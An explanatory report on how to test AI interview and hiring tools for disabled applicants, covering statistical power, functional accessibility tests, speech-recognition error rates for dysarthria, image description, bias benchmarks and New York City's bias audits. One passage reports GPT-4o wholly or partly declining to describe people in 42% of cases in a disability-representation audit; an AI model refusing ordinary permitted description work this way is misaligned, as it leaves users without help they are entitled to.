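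Even more data is needed when pass rates are low. In Trewin's example, 1,000 people, 50 of them disabled, apply for 20 interview places. Distinguishing a selection rate of 1.6% from one of 2%, again a ratio of 0.8, would take more than 7,500 disabled applicants, and so more than 150,000 applicants in total. Even the exclusion of every disabled applicant would be hard to distinguish from chance, because if the employer chose the 20 at random, all 50 disabled applicants would miss out more than one time in three.

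In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for a test of pass rates to detect a disadvantage. When half of all applicants fail, at least nine members of a group of ten must fail before the test detects one. When 90% fail, all members of a group of 35 must fail. The test can't detect a disadvantage in a smaller group even if every member fails, because that result is too likely to occur by chance.

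Measures that depend on who is suitable need still more people. Equal opportunity counts only the suitable applicants, so if one in four is suitable, the 190 becomes 760. In medicine, *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, found by simulation that 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap between groups. None of the 78 groups in its data was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

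### One label for very different people

These figures depend on the tool treating everyone in a group alike, which is least plausible for disability. Trewin describes disabled people as a collection of outliers, whose impairments differ in kind and severity and often change over time. Guo and colleagues write of a "long tail" of disabilities, many of which occur together. They note that tremor can vary within a day depending on when a person takes medication. A label the person supplied once on a form would not record this variation.

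Grouping such different people can hide a failure like that of the screen-reader users in Trewin's example, even in a large pool. Suppose they make up 5% of disabled applicants and all fail, while other disabled applicants pass at the same 50% rate as applicants without disabilities. The pass rate for disabled applicants is then 47.5%, an impact ratio of 0.95. By the formula above, an employer would need about 3,100 disabled applicants to detect the gap reliably, and by then about 155 screen-reader users would have failed the test.

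Splitting the group reveals the failure but leaves less data on each subgroup. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells, or groups of people who share the same answer to every question. Sex and deafness give four cells, a third attribute gives eight, and ten give 1,024. Even if applicants fell evenly into those 1,024 cells, the employer would need almost 195,000 applicants to have 190 in each. In practice, the cells for rare disabilities would be nearly empty. Testing each cell separately at 5% significance would also raise about 51 false alarms if the tool treated everyone alike, and a stricter threshold to prevent them would require more applicants.

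*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the part of a group's gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the margin of error includes zero, the group's score is zero. This discourages developers from sacrificing accuracy to close gaps that are only noise. But a small group can score zero even when the tool treats it very badly, so the employer should read that zero as a lack of evidence, not as a pass.

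### What one failure proves

Checking a functional requirement doesn't take group labels. Software breaches the hearing criterion if even one of its functions can't be used without hearing. If the interview software plays its questions aloud and offers no captions, transcript or signing, one tester can establish this in a few minutes, without any results from deaf applicants. The first tester to open the test with a screen reader would probably notice the screen-reader failure, whereas detecting it in the pass rates would take 3,100 disabled applicants.

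The tester has to try every available mode, because another may work even if one fails. It also makes sense to repeat a failed attempt, since the tester may have made a mistake.

Passing proves less. When captions appear, they show that the mode exists, but not how often it fails. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

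*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 trials without a failure. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean trials. The rule matters much more for an AI component such as a speech recogniser, whose results vary with the voice, the wording and the background noise, than for a conventional feature such as a keyboard shortcut, which usually does the same thing each time.

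The trials must also be independent. Thirty attempts by the same tester are not, because the tester knows where the buttons are after the third attempt and all 30 recordings contain the same voice. If ten people make three attempts each, and each person either always succeeds or always fails, 30 successful trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the software could still be failing about 26% of users.

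### People with two limitations

Functional requirements can also produce many combinations to test. Each of the eleven European criteria deals with one limitation, so a tester who wants to cover people with two limitations has 11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55 pairs to consider. Some pairs make little sense; for example, privacy is not an ability, and nobody has both no vision and limited vision. But if 40 pairs remain and the product has 20 functions, the tester still has 800 checks to do, and sets of three limitations would add many more.

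The tester has two advantages over an analyst comparing pass rates. The tester can turn off the screen and sound together to learn at least whether a mode exists for deafblind applicants, without finding anyone who is deafblind. One good mode can also cover many combinations of missing abilities. If an applicant can complete the whole interview by typing and reading on a braille display, that mode covers people who lack vision, hearing, speech or any combination of these.

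This shortcut does not work for pass rates. If 1% of applicants have one limitation, 1% have another and the two are unrelated, then one applicant in 10,000 has both. Finding 190 people with both would take 1.9 million applicants. Limitations often occur together, especially in old age. The number would then be lower, but seldom low enough for a single employer to reach.

### When a functional requirement sets an error rate

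Parity is easier to check when the groups are large and the employer already has the labels. A company that knows the sex of 5,000 applicants can compare pass rates in an afternoon, without working out what might be wrong with the tool. For rare disabilities, and for any product that nobody has used yet, it is much easier to check whether a suitable mode exists.

That advantage disappears when a functional requirement specifies how well the mode must work. Suppose a contract requires the speech recogniser to fail no more than 5% of speakers with dysarthria, and it actually fails 3%. Showing that the rate is below 5%, with the same significance and power as before, would take between 600 and 800 speakers with dysarthria, depending on the test used. That is more than the 390 per group needed to compare pass rates of 40% and 50%. The supplier also needs to know which speakers have dysarthria,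 so the requirement still depends on disclosure.

Disclosure is somewhat easier here, because speakers can volunteer for a study without telling a prospective employer anything, and the supplier can recruit them directly instead of waiting for them to appear among tens of thousands of applicants. But Guo and colleagues list problems that remain: whether some people with intellectual disabilities can give informed consent, how to make the recording process accessible, and whether any dataset can cover rare conditions. They also noted in 2019 that the successes in recognising deaf speech had come from models customised for particular users. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the recogniser will work for the next deaf applicant.

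Requiring only a way to type avoids these data and disclosure burdens, because one tester can check it, but it does not help people who would rather speak.

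## Turning a functional requirement into a test of an AI system

Some applicants would rather speak than type, and others depend on captions or on a description of what the screen shows. For all of them, the interview tool relies on AI components that may work well for one person and badly for the next. A buyer therefore has to measure how well each mode works as well as confirm that it exists. A workable procedure combines the logic of the accessibility standards with the methods of researchers who test AI with disabled users:

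1. List everything a user has to be able to do, including things no brochure mentions, such as correcting a mistake or asking for help.
2. For each function, write down every mode the product offers and the abilities or inputs that each mode needs.
3. Take those inputs away, one at a time and then in likely combinations. Turn off the screen, mute the sound, unplug the microphone, cover the camera, and play the speech recogniser recordings of atypical speech.
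4. Ask disabled people to carry out real tasks with the assistive technology they normally use.
5. Compare their success rate with a minimum and with other users' success rate, using limits set before the test.
6. Report the results separately for each ability category and, within a category, by severity. Researchers call these disaggregated results.

Steps 1 to 3 need only a copy of the product, some recordings and a patient tester. The supplier should fix any failure they reveal before the buyer takes up disabled people's time with step 4.

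The two limits in step 5 combine into one rule:

required success rate = the larger of *M* and (*R* − *G*),

where *M* is the minimum, *R* is the success rate of users outside the category and *G* is the largest gap the buyer will accept. Suppose *M* is 90% and *G* is five points. If 98% of other users succeed, 93% of blind users must succeed too. If only 92% of other users succeed, the rate for blind users must still reach 90%. Without the minimum, a tool that fails everybody equally would pass. Without the gap, a supplier could keep improving the tool for most users and leave blind users at 90% indefinitely.

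Setting the limits in advance stops anyone from deciding afterwards that a poor result was good enough. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) that pass-or-fail rules fixed beforehand kept them from adopting changes to their speech recogniser that suited only one panel of speakers.

The success rate should also cover the whole task. If an interview has eight steps and each step independently works for 98% of deaf applicants, only about 85% of those applicants will complete the interview without a failure.

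### Testing the interview tool

For the interview tool, a tester's worksheet might look like this:

| Function | What the usual mode needs | What the tester removes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invitation and begin | Sight and a mouse | Screen, then mouse | The interview starts with a screen reader and with the keyboard alone |
| Prove identity | A camera and the ability to aim it | Camera | The applicant gets through another way, without delay |
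| Take in the question | Hearing | Sound | The applicant can restate the question correctly |
| Give an answer | Speech the recogniser can transcribe | Microphone, then typical speech | The text sent for scoring says what the applicant meant |
| Check the answer | Sight | Screen | The applicant finds and corrects an error the tester has planted |
| Submit in time | Speed | Fast input | A slow typist or switch user can finish |

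The definitions of success need the most care. For example, asking applicants to restate the question would catch missing captions like those D.K. alleges, which counting completed interviews would miss.

Scoring needs a separate test. A human transcriber can type out what each participant said, word for word, and the tester can then run both that text and the recogniser's version through the scoring model. The difference between the two scores is the number of points that person lost because of the recogniser. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know who would be good at the job. It would not detect whether the scoring model favours long answers and so penalises people who type slowly, but participants who can both speak and type could answer similar questions each way to test for that.

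Suppose 200 people try the tool, ten of whom have severe dysarthria. Of the other 190, 184 succeed, and of the ten, five do. The overall success rate is high, at 94.5%, but the rate for people with severe dysarthria is only 50%. Ten people are too few to estimate that group's true rate precisely, but this result is bad enough to send the tool back to the supplier.

### Why a blank screen is not a blind user

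Unplugging a microphone simulates a missing input, but the tester learns little from it about what it is like to be unable to speak. Testers who forget this can report false barriers or miss real ones. A sighted tester with the screen off will probably fumble with a screen reader that a blind applicant has used for twenty years, and may mistake their own inexperience for a barrier. The same tester may also get past a real barrier without noticing it, because they remember where the buttons were and what the question said.

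Simulation can also mislead people about disability. In experiments that Arielle Silverman and colleagues published in 2015, participants who had just simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. People who wear a blindfold for a few minutes experience the shock of losing sight but have no time to develop the skills that blind people learn. A purchasing team that tries the tool this way might conclude that the job is unsuitable for blind applicants when the problem is the software.

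Actors imitating slurred speech are a poor substitute too, because real dysarthria varies by condition, by person and by time of day. Recordings that people with dysarthria have agreed to share are much better, but they don't show whether an applicant would repeat something more slowly, notice an error or give up and type, all of which affect whether the applicant gets through. Step 3 is an inexpensive way to find failures, but only step 4 can support a claim that the tool works.

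### Output that is present and wrong

If a person captions the recorded interview questions, the supplier can proofread the captions once and every deaf applicant will see the same correct text. The buyer should require this. AI captions and transcripts matter where nobody can prepare the text in advance, as with an applicant's answers or a live conversation.

The people who need such output are often the least able to catch its mistakes. If a speaker says "Describe a time you hired a colleague" and the caption reads "fired", a deaf applicant sees a plausible question and answers the wrong one. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind and low-vision people, describes the same problem with pictures. Blind users cannot independently confirm an AI description, and some think the software is more reliable than it is.

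A test should sort results into correct output, visible failures and silent errors, because a single accuracy figure counts both kinds of failure equally. If an app reports that a photograph is too blurred to read, the user can retake it or ask somebody, but if the app names the wrong medicine without warning, the user may swallow it.

### Recognising atypical speech

The richest evidence on atypical speech comes from the Speech Accessibility Project. It collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, ALS (a disease that progressively weakens the muscles) or the effects of a stroke. Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate:

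word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript.

In the years before the project, from 2008 to 2023, the lowest error rates fell fivefold for people without dysarthria but only threefold for people with it, according to Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. One cause was a shortage of data. The largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

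Their 2025 contest used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, and tested the entries on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The best of the 22 teams reached a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

That is a large improvement, but the average is weighted towards people who are fairly easy to understand. About three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project was recruiting only them when it made most of the recordings. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that when speech-language pathologists rated intelligibility in the challenge data on a seven-level scale, their ratings clustered at the mildest level.

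A second challenge followed in 2026. The entry by Nguyen and colleagues got 7.81% of characters wrong on the first hidden test set, half the official baseline of 15.26%. They adapted a public recogniser by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the project's recordings. In a separate analysis of one fine-tuned model, they sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them and measured errors on sentences that were not in the training data:

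| Share of characters Whisper got wrong | Speakers | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning helped the hardest-to-understand speakers most. The model's overall error on these sentences was 6.4%, but for a fifth of the speakers, nearly a third of the characters were wrong. The team also found that several changes that didn't affect the overall score made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. A supplier who checked only the average could ship such a change without noticing.

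The error rate for the worst-served speakers drops to about 16% when the analysis includes sentences from the model's training data. An applicant's answers are nearly always new sentences, so a buyer should ask for the higher error rate, measured only on sentences that were not in the training data.

In September 2025, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) found the same pattern in commercial products. It tested eight services on 732 recordings from eight people. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got 1% to 2% of words wrong, about the same as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong. AssemblyAI, which did best on severe speech, got 1.7% of words wrong on mild, 18.2% on moderate and 51.8% on severe speech. Its average over all the recordings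 works out to about 27%, which doesn't reflect its error rate at any of the three severity levels.

Error rates varied widely even within the "severe" category. The average error across the eight services was 49.3% for one speaker and 77.5% for another. The sample included only eight people, and suppliers have since released newer systems, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. The steep rise in errors with severity is better established because it also appears in the much larger 2026 data.

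A supplier might suggest asking applicants for their diagnosis and passing it to the recogniser. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested this approach on ten models that accept both sound and written instructions, using 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. The extra information made little difference to some models and harmed others. Giving Voxtral-Small a full clinical profile of the speaker raised its word error rate from 13.9% to 18.9%. Giving it the profile of someone with a different condition produced almost the same rate, 19.0%, so the model was evidently reacting to the extra text rather than its meaning.

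Fine-tuning the same model on the recordings, without clinical information, cut its error rate to 6.7%. On this evidence, an employer has no good technical reason to make applicants disclose a diagnosis to the software.

Word error rates also don't measure whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a speaker asks "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", with one word wrong out of five. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has two errors but keeps the meaning. Their contest therefore also used a score based partly on six readers' judgements of whether the meaning was preserved. The two scores nearly always agreed across the leading systems, so the word error rate is a reasonable way to compare products, but it is less useful for deciding whether one applicant's answer was transcribed with its meaning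 intact.

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that the word error rate alone cannot show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disorder. It describes training a recogniser on one person's voice and running it on that person's own devices, so the recordings stay there. The interview contract could similarly require the tool to accept text from whatever recogniser the applicant already uses. People with severe dysarthria may then be able to answer by voice even when the supplier's recogniser cannot transcribe their speech accurately.

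### Describing photographs that blind people take

Image description has a similar problem with test data, because sighted people usually take the photographs. A blind photographer may not know that a label is out of frame. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to identify products, then tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken. A sighted person could still identify the product in every photograph.

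| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| At least one problem, such as blur, bad framing or rotation | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Several problems at once | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

A supplier who tested GPT-4.1 on clear pictures could have truthfully reported 98.5% accuracy and sold a product that failed on a quarter of flawed ones. Newer models probably do better, but a buyer should ask for results on flawed pictures before assuming so.

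A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "beans" was not enough for a tin of kidney beans. The researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand because the usual automatic scores measure how closely a description's wording matches a reference text, and a description can match well while naming the wrong product. The strict standard reflects what users said they needed. For example, one respondent's app had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

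More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after several attempts. If users missed half the errors in descriptions of the flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 would have left them misinformed about one photograph in eight. This estimate is rough because people notice a missing brand name more easily than a wrong one.

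The interview tool may raise the same difficulty at its identity check if applicants have to photograph a passport, because a blind applicant must frame and focus on a small document without seeing it. Two-thirds of those who answered the question in the survey said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. Many also complained that the apps reported a bad picture without explaining how to fix it. A fair test would let blind participants position the passport and take the photograph themselves. If a tester positioned the passport and then turned off the screen, the test would leave out most of the difficulty. The test would also record how many attempts participants needed and whether the guidance helped.

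### Web pages that language models write

Developers increasingly use AI to write the web pages that a tool like this runs on. In 2025 Hyunjae Suh and colleagues compared web code from the language models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder with human-written code. The models' code was often more accessible on basic points such as colour contrast and text alternatives for images, but it did worse on ARIA attributes, the labels a screen reader uses to identify a custom-built control and whether it is open, closed or selected.

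Peya Mowar and colleagues watched 16 developers without accessibility training work with an AI coding assistant. The developers did not ask for accessible code, skipped manual steps such as replacing placeholder descriptions, and could not tell whether the result met accessibility standards. Better models may solve the first problem by writing accessible code without being asked, and today's models are far stronger than those in either study.

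Accessibility is hard to check, whoever writes the code. Traditional automatic checkers can find an image with no description, but they pass a picture of a submit button described as "image1". A page can therefore score well even if a screen-reader user can't complete it. For the interview tool, the test is whether such a user can start, pause, redo and submit an answer. The tester should repeat this test after each significant change to the page, because rewriting one control can break the labels on another.

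### Benchmarks that only mention a disability

Several benchmarks for "disability bias" measure something different. In *AccessEval* (2025), Panda, Agarwal and Patel paired 234 neutral questions with 2,106 versions that mention one of nine types of disability, and gave both sets to 21 language models. For example, one neutral question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and the paired version asks the same about children with vision impairments. Another model rated the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

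Depending on the model, between 23% and 57% of the answers that mentioned a disability scored at least 5% worse than their neutral partners. These figures count only the pairs in which the score fell, so random variation alone would produce a sizeable percentage. The question about blind children may also be harder to answer well. Still, statistical tests confirmed an average drop for at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and some of its advice was plainly wrong, such as recommending text-to-speech software for people who cannot hear.

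A related audit, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) by Panda, Yadav and Malviya, showed 15 models 200 artificial photographs of people. The models described each picture once with a neutral instruction and nine times with an instruction saying the person may have a certain kind of disability. In the paper's example, the description of someone working calmly at an office desk changes to "withdrawn and tense" when the instruction mentions mental health.

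A judging model found unsupported inferences of this sort in 94% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions. The figure for GPT-4o was under 3%, but GPT-4o wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. Telling the models to consider a disability arguably invites speculation, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

Both benchmarks test how a model treats an identity, but not whether anyone can use the model without sight, hearing or speech. A chatbot could handle every mention of blindness flawlessly in an app that doesn't work with any screen reader, and an app that everyone can operate could still give disabled people worse advice.

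The interview tool needs both kinds of test. To check for prejudice, a tester can submit the same answer with and without a sentence that mentions a disability and see whether the score changes. This test resembles the rule that a mark must stay the same when only the applicant's race is changed, and it belongs with bans on direct discrimination. The audit's findings are also a reason not to have a language model play a disabled participant in step 4, since the model may reproduce a stereotype.

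*MAP* (Armitage, Tsochantaridis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems give correct information about the accessibility of real places in Zurich. One task has 900 questions, such as whether a certain building has wheelchair-accessible parking. GPT-5.6 Terra without web search had the best overall result. The reference data fully supported 243 of its answers and contradicted 107, and most of the rest were cautious or impossible to verify.

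With web search, some models gave more supported answers but also more contradicted ones. GPT-5.2 went from none of either to 167 supported and 88 contradicted. For a wheelchair user about to cross the city, "I could not confirm this" is much more useful than a confident mistake, so the benchmark sensibly counts unconfirmed and contradicted answers separately. However, its reference data contain evidence about mobility features for 83% of the places but about hearing features for only 4%.

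### Estimating how many people a design excludes

Once testing has found several barriers, a supplier has to decide which to fix first. Demand-and-ability models can help. They rate how much a product demands of its users' vision, hearing, dexterity and so on, and compare those demands with survey data on what people can do. The best known is the exclusion calculator from the University of Cambridge's Engineering Design Centre, which draws on a survey of more than 7,000 people in Great Britain in 1996 and 1997. In general form, the estimate is:

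share excluded = total weight of people for whom at least one demand exceeds their ability ÷ total weight of everyone surveyed.

The weights make the sample resemble the population. Counting people, rather than adding separate totals for each ability, avoids counting anyone twice. Suppose the interview tool requires more hearing than 4% of adults have and more vision than 3% have. The share excluded could be from 4% to 7%, depending on how many people are in both groups. If 1% are in both, it is 6%. Captions alone would then restore access for only 3% of adults, because the 1% in both groups still could not see them.

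The survey predates smartphones, and some abilities have no doubt changed since. The method is also hard to apply to AI. A designer can state how large the print on a button is, but how clearly someone must speak for a recogniser to work is not a fixed level, and it may change with each update. The Speech Accessibility Project can't fill this gap by itself, because its volunteers are not a representative sample of the public.

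A low estimate of how many people a failure excludes should never excuse that failure. Alsayegh and Masood cite a figure of about 170 people in 100,000 with dysarthria, so an employer with 1,000 applicants might expect two to have it. The functional requirement in the contract protects both of them. Exclusion estimates are useful for deciding which failures to repair first, provided the supplier still repairs the others.

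Ability-based design, which Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues set out in 2011, is meant to reduce the demands a product places on people. The product adapts to what each person can do, so that people don't have to adapt to it or add equipment. In an earlier experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues, people with motor impairments did a set of pointing and clicking exercises, and software then built an interface to suit each person's results. The participants worked 26% faster with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' defaults and made 73% fewer errors. A speech recogniser trained on one user's voice follows the same idea.

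An adaptive product is harder to test because it has no single version to examine. Participants need to try it both before and after it has learned about them. The first attempt matters most in a job interview, which an applicant may take only once. The software also has to measure people's abilities to adapt to them, which carries the same privacy risk as inferring a disability from mouse movements.

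### Speed, accuracy and the applicant's own words

Success rates, times and error counts are easy to compare, but they may not measure what a person wanted from the tool. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) argue this in *It's Complicated* about communication aids, the devices and apps that people who cannot rely on speech use to compose messages. People speak at more than 150 words a minute, while someone using a text-based aid may manage only two. At that speed, an answer that takes a minute to say takes 75 minutes to write, and a three-minute limit allows only six words.

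AI can narrow the difference by predicting whole sentences, but a tired user may accept a suggestion that only approximates what they meant. The aid still does well on the usual measures, because it produced fluent text quickly. Frisch and colleagues warn that a high typing speed can hide a loss of "authentic voice or autonomy". In an interview, that loss could hurt the applicant, because the employer is judging them by those words. The paper also notes that listeners may wrongly assume the AI controls the message, so an interviewer might give the applicant too little credit for an answer that was entirely their own.

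It proposes several further measures:

- whether the message achieved its purpose, such as making a request that the other person understood;
- how often users correct a suggestion and how often they settle for one;
- physical effort, such as the number of switch presses per selection, and mental effort as users rate it in a questionnaire;
- diaries kept over weeks, since fatigue, medication and the progress of a disease all change what a person can do.

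The paper also criticises the common practice of having participants copy set phrases. Copying makes errors easy to count, but people normally express their own thoughts, using names and technical terms that predictive software handles badly. A test with everyday phrases would not show, for example, that an accountant cannot get the name of an accounting standard into an answer.

These proposals are based on argument rather than experiment, and some are too slow for an ordinary purchase. A buyer can't run a six-week diary study for every tool on a shortlist, and a one-off interview hardly needs one. Two additions to step 4 would take little effort. Participants can rate how tiring the interview was, and they can read or listen to the final text of each answer and say whether it is what they meant. If a blind participant approves a transcript that differs from the recording, the tester has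 also found a silent error.

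## What an outside auditor can check

A buyer can ask for a copy of the interview tool and run these tests before signing a contract, but a rejected applicant, a journalist or a disability organisation usually has only what the tool shows its users and what the employer or supplier publishes. The best-known published document on group parity is the bias audit that New York City requires from employers who hire with AI. The best-known one on functional requirements is the accessibility conformance report, in which a supplier states how far its product meets each clause of an accessibility standard.

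### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the rules to employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must then publish a summary.

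Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose how their hiring tools' pass rates differ between groups, but it sets no minimum for parity. An employer whose tool passes Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants can comply by publishing that figure, without changing the tool. Other laws may forbid the disparity, but discrimination claims go to a different city agency from the one that enforces Local Law 144. Publication gives outsiders the figure they would need to check a group-parity requirement.

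Several rules make that number less informative. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group of 79 among 4,000 applicants can go unreported. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, for example from a name. This avoids errors from wrong guesses, but everyone who did not answer is counted as "unknown", and the summary must state how many people that is. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use other employers' data or "test data", which means any data that did not come from real use of the tool. The agency has set no standards for test data.

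The law requires no figures on disability, only that employers, when notifying applicants about the tool, explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. If an applicant followed those instructions and was refused, the published audit would not show it. Because of the 2% rule, adding disability to the list of groups would do little for people with rare conditions such as dysarthria, which affects roughly 0.17% of people.

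### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed D.K.'s claims against HireVue, so they are not neutral about hiring software. But the team published its data and code for others to check.

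Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Employers had put them on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere, and some later replaced an audit with a newer one at the same web address. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, reports that in an earlier search by Lucas Wright and colleagues, only 5% of 391 employers had posted one.

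An outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is breaking New York City's AI hiring law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

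At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found. This is compatible with the earlier result from Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

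The data behind the ratios were often hard to interpret. In 16% of the reports, the auditor had used test data, which in one case meant scores from a random number generator. Such an audit doesn't show how the tool treats real applicants. For 62% of the audits, the team could not work out which job the tool was for. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because the auditors had compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

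JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue's tools that seem to share some results. The law lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the others were hiring for different kinds of jobs. But a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it.

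### Applicants whose sex nobody recorded

The most common problem was missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. This occurred in 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose the interview tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 45% ÷ 50% = 0.90, which is above 0.8. The summary also lists 40 applicants of unknown sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, then 45 of 140 women passed, or 32%, and the ratio is 0.64. If all 40 were women who passed, the women's rate is 61%, higher than the men's 50%. Adding just 13 rejected women from the unknown group would bring the ratio below 0.8.

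Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for the published audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* passed, and there are *u* applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true pass rate lies between:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*) ÷ (*n* + *u*).

Dividing both ends of the range for a group's pass rate by the pass rate of the most successful group gives a range for the group's impact ratio. The lower end was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios, including those whose published value was already below 0.8.

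This calculation assigns every unknown applicant to the group being examined, which is unlikely to be right for any group. When the team instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools breach the four-fifths rule. The true number could be much lower, but nobody can determine it from the published summaries.

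Employers could narrow the range by also publishing the pass rate of applicants whose group is unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If people who withheld their sex passed far less often than everyone else, readers would at least know to ask why.

### One ratio for many jobs

Even with complete labels, a single ratio can hide large differences between jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) analysed 4 million applications screened by one supplier's algorithms. Of the applications from Black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the results showed adverse impact on Black applicants under the US standard. The equivalent figure for Asian candidates was 14.74%. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since pass rates vary a lot in small groups.

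In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that earlier research averaged results across all the positions a supplier screens for. Averaging can hide a disparity within one type of job. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each apply for finance jobs. The tool passes 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 20 Black and 40 white applicants for the finance jobs. An audit that pools the jobs gives an impact ratio of 1, because 80 of 200 applicants pass in each group, even though Black applicants for the finance jobs pass at half the white rate.

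Among people in the same data who had applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. An auditor who examined only one employer could not detect this pattern.

An overall impact ratio can also hide disparities between application and hiring. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. This gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But when the researchers followed candidates through each stage, they found five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. Finding these disparities required records from every stage, which an employer's published summary does not contain.

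### Who checks the bias audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 over its first two years. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that conducts bias audits under the law, describes the review in detail. The city agency had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

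These are potential violations, and the agency declined to investigate them all fully. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover companies that published none. Still, two sets of officials drew very different conclusions from the same public documents, which suggests that ordinary applicants would learn little from them.

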